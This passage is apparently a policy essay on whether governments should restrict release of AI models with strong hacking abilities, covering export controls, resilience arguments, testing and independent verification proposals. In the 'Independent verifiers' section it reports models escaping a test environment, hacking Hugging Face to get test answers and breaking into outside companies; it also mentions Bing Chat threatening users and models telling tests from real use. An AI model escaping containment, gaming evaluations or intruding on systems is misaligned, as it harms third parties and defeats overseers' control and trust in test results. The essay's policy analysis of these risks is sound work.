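Whether a release is permanent depends mainly on who holds the model's parameters. In June Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer within hours of the government's order. No developer could do that with an open-weight model. Even so, attackers who lose access to a model keep the exploits they have built and the data they have stolen. Someone could also steal a hosted model's parameters or train a copy on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic's framework would require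 developers to guard against theft and watch for distillation.

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose strong restrictions and expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take time to adopt it, but they concede that an attacker can skip that process. A criminal could try a new model on the day of its release. Criminals have other constraints, however, such as a shortage of people to negotiate ransoms and move money. They may also have to get past identity checks, monitoring and classifiers if the model runs on a provider's servers, though they can usually remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

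Early access helps defenders only if they can use the time. Anthropic's framework calls for enough public funding to handle 10 to 100 times the current volume of reported flaws, each in under seven days. This implies that finding flaws faster will achieve little unless people can also process and fix them faster. The head start may also be short, since Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. Access limits can also fail, and ARI cites a case in which unauthorised users got into Mythos. It concludes that checks before release are "necessary but insufficient".

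An open-weight developer can also give defenders early access, but the defenders permanently lose that advantage on the day of release. A company that serves its model can keep a less restricted version for vetted users after the public launch, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

Waiting to see harm from real attacks means accepting some victims. But researchers can measure uplift in trials without harming anyone, and ARI wants companies to report incidents so that officials can learn from near misses. Advocates of restricting release therefore have a good reason not to wait for real attacks, but they still need to produce other evidence.

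It also matters whether small attacks would come before large ones. If they did, a government could learn from the early cases and order a company to tighten access to a model it hosts, but it could not do this for a model whose weights were already public. But there may be no useful warning. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

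### What a high bar of proof does

The Challenger example comes from *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025). They value evidence but argue that too high a standard of proof for regulation favours inaction. If only restrictions have to meet that standard, models are released whenever evidence is scarce. Regulators could also neglect some harms, even serious ones, because they are hard to study in a laboratory.

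The companies that hold much of the evidence may have reasons not to gather or share it. In February 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Casper and colleagues quote common legal advice against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A company that never studies how criminals use its model can truthfully say that it knows of no harm.

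The paper compares calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s. It quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that a "demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is imperfect because the tobacco companies were disputing existing evidence, while much of the evidence on cyber uplift does not exist yet. By 1964 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. AI companies also don't always hide what their models can do. Anthropic, for example, published a long account of Mythos Preview's hacking skills. But companies have less reason to publish reports of their customers' crimes, which would be less flattering.

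The paper gives only limited support to release bans. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules such as registration, risk assessments and incident reports. A release ban is a substantive rule, while a compulsory test is a process rule, at least if failing it doesn't prevent a launch.

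### Where precaution would stop

Kapoor and Narayanan object that precaution has no natural stopping point. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck. A government determined to stop a capability from spreading would therefore have to restrict open-weight models, then ordinary access to commercial ones, and might end up licensing every release. The same reasoning would apply to the next technology. Kapoor and Narayanan want advocates of precaution to say in advance which of these measures they would support.

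A rule can meet this objection if it specifies what triggers it and when it ends. Anthropic's framework partly does this. Under one option, the agency could act only on the listed violations, regardless of its own view of the risk, and under another it would have to sue. It could impose emergency restrictions, but they would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. Anthropic's later draft bill would limit the government further, to cases of imminent catastrophe. Sexton also wants blocks on release to be temporary and, where possible, reversible.

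The triggers, however, remain vague. Anthropic's framework attaches no number to "significant risk", and ARI leaves officials to decide what qualifies for approval. The June order against Anthropic had no public standard or end date. Senators asked the administration to disclose the process and standards it uses to limit access to models (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue in *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026) that future AI risks will be harder to address case by case, which is a reason to settle such standards early.

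Anthropic's own restriction was to end when safeguards improved, with no date set. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public after 63 days. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasted this with the company's earlier view that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic still kept some access selective, and in October it set up three tiers for security professionals that cover its current and future models. The practice of giving some users more access than others therefore looks permanent, even though restrictions on any one model may be temporary.

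### Who gains from the rules

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Both suspicions are reasonable. Large companies can absorb the cost of audits and reports more easily than new rivals, and a warning that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises its abilities. The free credits encouraged major companies to build their security work around an Anthropic product that they would later pay for. But the proposed thresholds exempt small developers, and Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of its best model.

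The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* raises a related concern that ever-tighter limits on access could concentrate control of AI. Opponents of restriction have interests too. Casper and colleagues found that a prominent 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not list ties that five of its 17 authors had to for-profit companies, including Meta. The authors later added a note that some affiliations were missing.

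These interests are a reason to seek evidence from people who do not sell models. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, confirmed that Mythos Preview was ahead of earlier models, though its tests could not show whether the model could break into well-defended networks. Government reviewers may also have conflicts of interest. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that officials should not review a company's model while their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with that company. This rule could have kept Pentagon officials from reviewing Anthropic's models during the Pentagon's dispute with the company.

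## The case that policy has run ahead of the evidence

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will help some criminals. But in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that limits on what AI companies may release need a strong justification, and that governments would do better to strengthen society's defences. Many security professionals also opposed restrictions in 2026, mostly because of their knowledge of how attackers work.

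### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it has three features. One is precaution, which means restricting an activity because of harm the government expects but has not yet seen. They think this is sometimes warranted, but the harm may never come, or may take a form nobody predicted. Precaution is harder to justify if a milder measure would reduce the same risk.

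Another is a burden on people who did not cause the harm. A ban on a model restricts its developer and all its customers because a few people might misuse it. The last is bypassing normal lawmaking, as when a president declares an emergency. Legislatures are slow, but they make governments answer for the liberties they restrict. An intervention can be extraordinary without all three features, but it needs a stronger justification for each one it has.

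By this measure, the June order against Anthropic was extreme. The government published no evidence of harm, law-abiding customers lost both models, and the Commerce Department acted without Congress. California's SB 53 is also precautionary, but it needs less evidence because the state legislature passed it and it mostly requires disclosure. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary pre-release testing fairly mild. Trump's executive order was still a rumour when they wrote, and they thought that such testing, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. Their argument therefore counts much more against the compulsory approval that Sexton wants than against CAISI's agreements.

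The three features do not settle how much evidence is enough, and they leave out the size of the expected harm, so a ban that might prevent a nationwide blackout scores the same as one that might prevent some credit card fraud. Kapoor and Narayanan explain why they don't simply weigh expected losses against costs in *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe can't work from past records, as a car insurer can, or calculate the odds exactly, as a poker player can, and their figures often differ by orders of magnitude. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

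This objection is stronger for AI takeover than for cyberattacks, where forecasters can start from decades of records, though these are patchy.

### Resilience as the alternative

Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2025 that the main defences against misuse must be outside the model, because a model often lacks the context to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A request for a persuasive email could come from a marketing department or a fraudster. The fraud comes from combining that email with a list of targets and a stolen account, and the model may never have access to either. Email filters, browsers and operating systems are better placed to stop the fraud.

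Governments and companies handled earlier threats this way. Worms, programs that copy themselves between computers, caused billions of dollars in damage in the internet's early years. Software makers responded with safer browsers and operating systems, automated tests, quicker patches and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). For AI, Kapoor and Narayanan want schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses to get AI-assisted red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also want bug bounties to cover more than tech companies' products.

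These defences work whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or none at all. Restriction relies on a single barrier, which a breakthrough that made models cheap to train could remove. The damage would then be worse if nobody had strengthened the defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have mostly failed to provide the resilience they propose. It requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and organisations, while the executive branch can restrict a model on its own. They think this is why restriction is tempting, but it also means that resilience may come too late for the next model. In *Anthropic Mythos*, the entrepreneur Steve Blank (2026) expects that better security at the largest organisations will not spread to the rest, and that the many other systems will stay unpatched for years.

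A government can also limit access to advanced models while supporting better defenses. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that limiting access might help in the short run, and defenders could use that time to fix their systems.

### Bug-finding tools and encryption

The main precedent for this view is fuzzers and other automated bug-finding tools, such as symbolic execution engines, which work out what inputs would send a program down each possible path. Anyone could download these tools, but they became a core part of defence because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing and the security industry paid for much of the development.

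AI models resemble fuzzers in some respects. They produce flaw reports that both attackers and defenders can use, and a company can still test its own code more easily than an outsider can. But a fuzzer typically reports only that a program has crashed, and a skilled person then has to work out why and write an exploit. Mythos Preview could find the flaw, work out its cause and write the exploit. A fuzzer also cannot steal passwords or move through a network, whereas an AI agent may be able to carry out a whole attack. Kapoor and Narayanan now recognise this difference. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in AI as Normal Technology in September 2026, they call cyberoffence an urgent risk because agents can carry it out autonomously.

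Joshua Saxe, a security researcher who founded Meta's team for testing models' cyber capabilities, offers a closer precedent in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*. He cites Metasploit, a toolkit for running exploits, and Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. Both raised the same fears, and he thinks those who expected them to benefit defenders were right. Both help directly with attacks, but a person still has to operate them.

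AI may also widen the gap between attackers and defenders faster than defenders can respond. Defenders have caught up after each advance by attackers for three decades, but Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, warned after Mythos Preview's launch that this depended on the gap being one they could close.

The other precedent is encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. In the 1990s the US government feared that criminals would use encryption to hide from the police. It put export controls on encryption software, proposed requiring backdoors so that it could read encrypted data, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

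In June 2026, the Commerce Department again used export controls on software that defenders wanted. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, just as nobody could recall the code on the T-shirts. But encryption mainly protects its users, and officials worried about what criminals might hide with it, whereas an exploit can do damage directly. Control is also more practical for a model that runs on the developer's servers, as Anthropic showed when it switched off Fable 5 within hours.

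Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that not every precedent favours openness. Terrorists' use of dynamite led to a lasting expansion of FBI surveillance, which Americans accepted. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first version would have banned all bomb-making instructions from the internet. Congress eventually passed a version limited to people who knowingly aid a crime, which put the burden on those responsible for the harm.

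Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the early internet brought a period of serious harm, when attackers briefly had a huge advantage and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They find it plausible that government action to improve security would have reduced the damage. They expect AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again and put schools, hospitals and small government agencies at real risk. So even if defenders win in the end, there may be many victims first.

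### The view from security practice

A Reuters analysis, carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star on 20 May 2026, brought practitioners' doubts to a wide audience. Isaac Evans of Semgrep described "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". By then, banks had met officials in several countries, and the White House was considering release rules.

The practitioners Reuters interviewed were more worried about repairs. One researcher with early access to Mythos said the hard part was confirming flaws, deciding which mattered and fixing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cyber official, said adversaries "have gotten really good without AI" and that some ransomware attacks took less than an hour. Anthony Grieco of Cisco compared an unprepared organisation using Mythos to a cyclist in a Formula One car. Users needed plenty of computing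 power and well-designed software around the model to get the most from it.

Only selected organisations had Mythos Preview at the time, so the lack of a hacking wave is weak evidence of what a public release would have done. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street expected the technical barriers to fall "pretty quickly". Google had also just reported that a major crime group had used AI to find an unknown flaw and planned to exploit it on a large scale.

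Saxe went further in June and argued that defenders gain more from these models than attackers do. Companies he worked for regularly hired testers to break into their networks, and the testers usually succeeded. If attackers can already get in when they choose, new flaws help them little. Defenders have more work than they can do, and AI might eventually give them a hundred agents for every human engineer. He thinks students, start-ups and ordinary security staff all need access to the best models for that to happen.

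He also points out that AI had not caused a surge in successful attacks. Many intrusions go unnoticed, but he would expect a large increase to show up in the ones people detect. The lack of a surge is reasonable evidence about the tools attackers were already using in mid-June, but weaker evidence about Fable 5, which had been on sale for only three days when Anthropic disabled it.

Saxe's argument also depends on defenders adopting the tools. CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that defenders could gain more from AI if it works reliably and they keep up with faster discoveries, but calls this advantage "far from guaranteed". Saxe has since co-founded a security company, and Evans runs one. Both may have a commercial interest in broad access to good models, just as Anthropic may have an interest in strict rules.

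Sceptics often combine the claims that the models' abilities are overstated, that attackers do not need the models, and that restrictions would fail anyway, but each claim needs a separate answer.

### Whether the capability is overstated

The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport argued in April that Mythos Preview was a modest advance on models that had worried researchers for years. GPT-4 could already exploit most of the known flaws it was given in a 2024 study, and Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown ones. On one security benchmark, Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 66.6%. Newport also cited an experiment by the AI security expert Stanislav Fort, in which eight cheap existing models found a flaw that Anthropic had publicised.

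A reader of Newport's article pointed out a serious problem with that last comparison. Fort's company, AISLE, had given the models the faulty section of code, often with hints, while Mythos had to find such flaws in whole programs. AISLE itself called its results an upper bound on the models' performance in a fully autonomous search. The benchmark gap is also bigger than it looks, since the share of failed tasks fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who now advises Anthropic, said in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that the model had found 27-year-old bugs in code that everyone thought was secure.

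Anthropic's Firefox results (181 working exploits, compared with two for Opus 4.6) are the best evidence of a large jump in capability. Newport notes a criticism that the attack worked only with some common security features switched off. This limitation reduces the danger to Firefox users but doesn't explain the difference between the models.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, makes a more careful version of the claim. He told Hendrix (2026), in *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, that Mythos is probably the best model for finding bugs and very good at writing exploits, but not an unbeatable "cyber God".

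Newport and Stamos spoke in April and June. By September, Kapoor and Narayanan had concluded that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity. The strong version of the claim now has little support.

### Whether attackers need better exploits

A model may be as capable as its developer claims and still make little difference to crime. In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, Saxe argues that attackers choose the easiest way to get what they want, which is usually a simple phishing message, a stolen password or an unpatched flaw. If capability alone drove attacks, cheap chatbots, cloned voices and deepfakes should have caused a flood of fraud and misinformation. He saw far less than people had predicted, although these tools are much easier to use than a new exploit.

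A commenter disagreed, citing FBI figures that show reported losses rising from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. The totals alone cannot show how much of this almost fivefold increase came from AI.

Adrian Sanabria's *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (2026) gives a better reason for concern. Before the 2016 breach of Uber, two criminals used a script to collect more than 100,000 working passwords and other credentials. They broke into Uber and had time to use only one other set before their arrest. As Saxe would expect, they had plenty of ways in but lacked time and labour. AI agents could supply that labour, so the number of attacks could rise even if better exploits made no difference.

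Attackers face other constraints besides labour. In their September essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that most cybercriminals use surprisingly simple technology and that their main difficulty is making money from an attack. That difficulty matters less to a vandal or a government that wants to disrupt an enemy. They also liken what may be coming to the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988 and whose creator was not trying to make money.

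Saxe's essay predates the summer, but this claim has held up better than the claim that the capability is overstated. However, it describes most attackers, and a few unusual ones could cause much of the harm.

### Whether restriction would work

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren (2026) argued in June that rapid progress in open-weight models had overtaken the debate over Mythos. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had issued a warning that week, and he took it as a sign that they no longer thought it possible to keep such capabilities from malicious users.

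Stamos had already organised an open letter against the June export controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatures on 14 June, and the letter had nearly 150 two days later. The signers argued that the government had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Like Anthropic, they maintained that other models could also do what had alarmed officials, which was to write a "proof of concept". A proof of concept demonstrates that a flaw is real, and security teams use it to understand and fix the flaw.

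Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, saw Amazon's findings and described the prompts as defensive work. She said on X that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Security leaders feared that companies would remove such abilities from their models to avoid punishment.

There is some tension in the letter, because if other models can do the same work, attackers gain little from Fable 5 but defenders also lose little without it. The signers could answer that even a small improvement helps overworked defenders more than it helps attackers who already succeed, and that answer depends on Saxe's argument.

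The criticism also applies less to Project Glasswing, which gave defenders a model that attackers did not have. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who favours stronger AI safety measures, supported the programme in *Claude Mythos #2* as a way to patch important software before such abilities spread. But he called the export controls a fiasco in *The Once And Future Fable #4*, partly because they had cut off the NSA's access to Mythos. His position is consistent, because a temporary restriction can help if defenders have the model in the meantime. How much time defenders get depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up.

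### How the position changed in the autumn

Most of these arguments date from April to June 2026, before powerful open-weight models and the autumn's attacks provided a harder test. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who favours open models, wrote in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become open-weight in April. He considered the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 comparable, and saw little public evidence of change more than a month after its release. He thought people who feared such models had made a prediction that events could disprove.

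A wave of critical software flaws then became public in October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period. He still thought exploits were only part of an attack. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it.

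Kapoor and Narayanan had also changed their position by September. They were still uncertain whether AI would favour attackers, but thought urgent action was warranted, given the evidence that widespread attacks might soon be possible. Saxe said in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* the same month that AI had so far favoured defenders, but that risk was looming and no US government body was tracking all the signs of it.

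## The case for rules that produce the missing evidence

Advocates and opponents of restriction both complain that the evidence on harm is poor. Some researchers think the law should first improve that evidence by requiring companies and agencies to test models, record what happens after launch and share the results. Restrictions would follow if the results justified them. Casper and colleagues, who warn against demanding too much proof before acting, argue that producing evidence should be the first goal of AI regulation. Narayanan, who opposes most restrictions, has also backed such measures.

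### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work or do harm. If they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

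Waiting may not resolve the dilemma. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Models have become better at telling tests from real use, and companies have commercial reasons to keep what they know private. Evidence also goes out of date quickly. Their report covers research published before December 2025, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about four months later.

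In July 2025, 20 AI researchers, including Narayanan, described in the journal *Science* how policy could help produce evidence faster. They listed AI-enabled hacking among the risks for which there is only partial evidence and experts' predictions differ widely. They wrote that governments should encourage testing before release, by outsiders as well as companies, and that testers should disclose who paid them, how much time and access they had, and whether they were free to publish bad results. They also wrote that governments should monitor harm more closely after release. Nobody had yet settled which companies must report incidents, what counts as an incident and who needs to know.

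The *Science* paper also calls for legal protection for outside researchers. To measure how easily criminals could misuse a model, researchers often have to get past its safeguards, which breaks most companies' terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit. A "safe harbour" would protect researchers who follow set rules and report their findings responsibly. The paper also recommends stronger cyber defences, since existing security is inadequate even without AI. It suggests "if-then" rules because people who disagree about when evidence will appear can still agree on what to do if it does.

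Casper and colleagues had criticised a 2024 article by 17 of the same researchers for goals so vague that existing reports arguably already met them. The 2025 proposals are more specific and overlap with 15 measures that Casper and colleagues recommend, such as model registration, outside risk assessments, reports on use after release and whistleblower protection. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues counted nine of the 15 in place in the EU and one in the United States, its testing institute. The case for these measures doesn't depend on a particular risk being real, so people can support them without settling the dispute over Mythos.

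### Voluntary testing through existing agencies

Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, who teaches law at the University of Texas, want to use existing agencies and powers. In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), published four weeks before Trump signed his order, they propose that developers let CAISI test their models two or three weeks before a general launch.

If CAISI's objective, published evaluations showed that a model would expose critical infrastructure, public bodies or companies to attack, CAISI would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. CISA's director would decide whether a "significant incident" was likely to occur imminently. If so, CISA could draw on a response fund to look for weaknesses, hunt for intruders and protect networks. The developer could still launch the model on schedule.

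Ball and Frazier doubt that the president can legally force companies to submit models, but they expect companies to agree. A company that skipped the test just before an election, for example, might get the blame for any cyberattack on the vote.

Two or three weeks would be enough to alert defenders but not to fix much software. Anthropic allows maintainers up to 135 days for even a single flaw. The response fund also depends on a judgement about harm. Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a model like Mythos would probably qualify, because even a couple of dozen malicious users could cause widespread economic damage. Testing the model alone could not confirm this claim about uplift.

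### Rules for large developers

Ball had earlier set out a broader plan with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argue that the main task of regulation, at least for now, is to reduce uncertainty about the risks. They want rules to apply to large developers instead of particular models.

A threshold based on training compute can miss small but capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly took fewer than the 10²⁶ operations that a California bill of that year would have used as its threshold. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities gives companies a reason not to look for them, because finding one would bring the company under the rules.

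Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore suggest covering any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company might have to disclose regularly whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its models, and how it had tested for them. It might also have to disclose any major decision likely to increase capabilities substantially or add a substantial marginal risk of severe harm. The reports could go to the public, the government or another suitable body. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what should happen next, but mention options ranging from disclosure alone to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face.

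A rule that applies to the whole company avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. If a law required a report on each new model, lawyers could argue over whether Anthropic owed one report or two for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differed only in their safeguards. A company-wide rule would require Anthropic to report the new capability and how it planned to offer it.

Companies might try to escape the rules by splitting their spending among subsidiaries, but courts can already treat related companies as one, and few firms could plausibly be at the frontier. Dangerous capabilities that spread to developers well behind the frontier are a harder problem, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to it. If that happens, they would support massive investment in protecting infrastructure, much as Kapoor and Narayanan do. It may already have happened for cyber skills, if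 Lambert was right that the open-weight GLM-5.3 was comparable to Mythos Preview.

### Independent verifiers

Disclosure rules still rely on companies to examine themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to get the test answers. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. The public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, as Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*.

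Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed independent verifiers. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes that the government decide how safe AI systems must be and license private organisations to check whether they are. The verifiers would examine the models directly with their own tools, which Fathom compares to a crash test.

Fathom's first version of the plan, in *The Solution to the Preemption vs Patchwork Debate*, was voluntary. Companies that passed verification would get a seal of approval and possibly some protection from lawsuits. By June 2026, Fathom thought verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, including cyber risks, and voluntary for lesser harms.

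According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to give a verifier access to unredacted records. The verifier would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary. A separate auditor would check each year whether large developers were following their own safety frameworks. The summary provides for publishing a redacted version of the audit but does not mention a duty to publish the verifier's assessment, so the public might never see the more useful of the two.

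Developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, which gives the verifiers a reason to be lenient. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recommends compulsory liability insurance instead, because insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a risk. Fathom (2026) replies that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable in practice, but that might happen only after someone had been hurt. Insurers may also still need verifiers, because, as Freedman and Hadfield note, they have no trusted outside assessments of catastrophic AI risk on which to base their decisions.

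Officials could also do the checking themselves. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* recommends giving officials strong powers to gather information and discretion to act on it, so that they can build expertise while much remains uncertain. That would probably take a much larger agency than CAISI.

### How a rule can follow the evidence

Collecting evidence achieves little if the results cannot change policy. An expiry date helps because anyone who wants to keep a restriction must justify it again. Under the FRONTIER Act, emergency orders would lapse after 45 or 90 days, and the government could renew the 90-day orders only with a new finding. A whole programme can be reviewed in a similar way. Fathom explains that Connecticut's new pilot scheme will approve up to five verifiers, and a University of Connecticut institute will then recommend whether to make the scheme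 permanent.

Scheduled retesting matters because a model's abilities depend partly on the tools, memory and computing budget available to it, so better tools can make an old model more dangerous. A model's marginal risk can also fall if a rival releases something just as capable. The tests need updating too. Under a June draft of the federal bill, verifiers could have lost their licences for using obsolete methods, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

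A rule also needs a default for when evidence is missing. If the default is always release, a developer can gain by delaying a study. If it is always restriction, an agency can block a model by doing nothing. One solution is to set the default against whoever caused the delay. For instance, a restriction would continue if the developer failed to provide access, but lapse if the agency missed its deadline.

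Finally, a restriction should come with conditions for loosening it. The June order against Anthropic had no public conditions, so nobody outside the talks could tell what the company had to do. The FRONTIER Act would require each emergency order to state such conditions, and the Commerce Secretary to lift the order once the developer met them.

### One invented rule over six months

Suppose a law covers every developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The developer must give its model to CAISI and a licensed verifier 30 days before a launch. If the model can build exploits that no public model can, the developer may still launch it, but for 60 days only vetted security teams can use its hacking abilities.

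During those 60 days, the verifier runs a trial that compares people using the new model with people using the best public one. The restriction ends if the trial shows no meaningful gain. If the developer delays the trial, the restriction continues until the results arrive, but if the verifier or CAISI is late, the restriction lapses. CAISI retests the model every 90 days and after major updates. Any further restriction lasts 45 days and can be renewed only with a new finding. CAISI publishes a summary of every result.

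The table follows an invented model under this rule.

| Days after launch | New evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | In tests before launch, the model built exploits for 45 of 100 flaws, and the best public model for 15 | The launch goes ahead, but only vetted teams get the hacking abilities. CISA warns hospitals and state governments |
| 60 | The trial is unfinished because the developer provided accounts two weeks late | The restriction continues |
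| 74 | Moderately skilled people build exploits for 22 of 100 flaws with the new model and 20 with the best public one | The restriction ends |
| 90 | A scheduled retest finds no change | Nothing changes |
| 120 | After an update, the model can work unattended for days and break into a simulated company network that it could not enter before | Only vetted teams can run it unattended, for 45 days |
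| 150 | A new open-weight model breaks into the same network | CISA warns companies |
| 165 | CAISI has no fresh evidence that the restriction still reduces risk | The restriction lapses |

At launch, the model scored three times as high as its best rival on the test, but the trial found little uplift for participants. That would justify lifting the restriction only if the trial was large enough to detect a difference that mattered. The decision on day 165 is based on attackers now being able to get the same ability elsewhere, not on the model having become safe. Restricting it would mainly inconvenience its customers, and the government would do better to help defenders.

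The rule has drawbacks. Security workers outside the vetted teams go without a useful tool for 74 days. Six months is also too short to learn much from crime statistics, so the rule would work better if companies also had to report misuse.

### Where these rules could fail

Voluntary testing can become compulsory in practice. Agencies that buy AI can first prefer tested models and later require testing, as Tillipman (2026) explains in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*. Their contractors then demand the same from suppliers. FedRAMP, the federal security scheme for cloud services, began as guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to the government, and later became law.

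The pressure on AI companies in June was more direct. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the administration now in effect licenses frontier models. It cites the export controls on Anthropic and an Axios report in July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" to launch GPT-5.6. The think tank wants Congress to limit the government to temporary restrictions, with disclosure and review by the courts. By contrast, an article in Just Security argues that the June order's main flaw was leaving the review voluntary.

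Both criticisms support a law that states openly what companies must do. Compulsory testing, with strict limits on the government's power to block a model, might leave a company freer than a voluntary scheme run by a customer it cannot risk offending.

Secret thresholds are a more serious problem for this approach, because the public learns nothing from the tests. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said people outside the process "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" in the White House framework. The Next Web noted that companies cannot publicly challenge those benchmarks either. In August, ARI (2026) accused the administration of "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The best-known cases are Anthropic's two models and GPT-5.6, but secrecy makes it hard to tell whether there were others.

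Tillipman thinks the government can keep the test tasks secret without hiding the whole standard. She proposes that CAISI publish a common method and accredit outside assessors, and that the NSA supply details of threats in a classified annex. Developers, courts and Congress could then understand what a result meant, without developers seeing the tasks in advance. The government has moved in the other direction. A week after Trump signed the order, officials told CAISI to stop reporting publicly on its assessments while agencies put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites.

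Disclosure may also fail to change what companies do. A developer could publish an alarming test result and launch the model anyway. Casper and colleagues expect records to have more force if courts can compare them across developers. A company that knew of a danger and did less about it than its competitors would then find its conduct hard to defend. But this works only after someone sues. Fathom wants the FRONTIER Act to give the government more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

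Developers may object that disclosure is costly and will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already promised to do some of the most burdensome work, such as risk assessments. They add that if stricter rules follow, it will be because the information persuaded lawmakers.

Evidence could still come too late. Casper and colleagues cite the hole in the ozone layer. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it. Officials could similarly use tests and trials to learn which kinds of attack to watch for. Limiting access during the first weeks also reduces the harm that can occur while researchers collect evidence.

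That works only while the developer controls the model. Under the invented rule, CAISI could limit unattended use on day 120 because the model ran on the developer's servers. With an open-weight model, a government would have to choose between delaying release until the trial ended and allowing release with little evidence beyond test scores. If a foreign company posted the model online without warning, officials could not test it before attackers could use it.

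## What tests of models alone show about attacks

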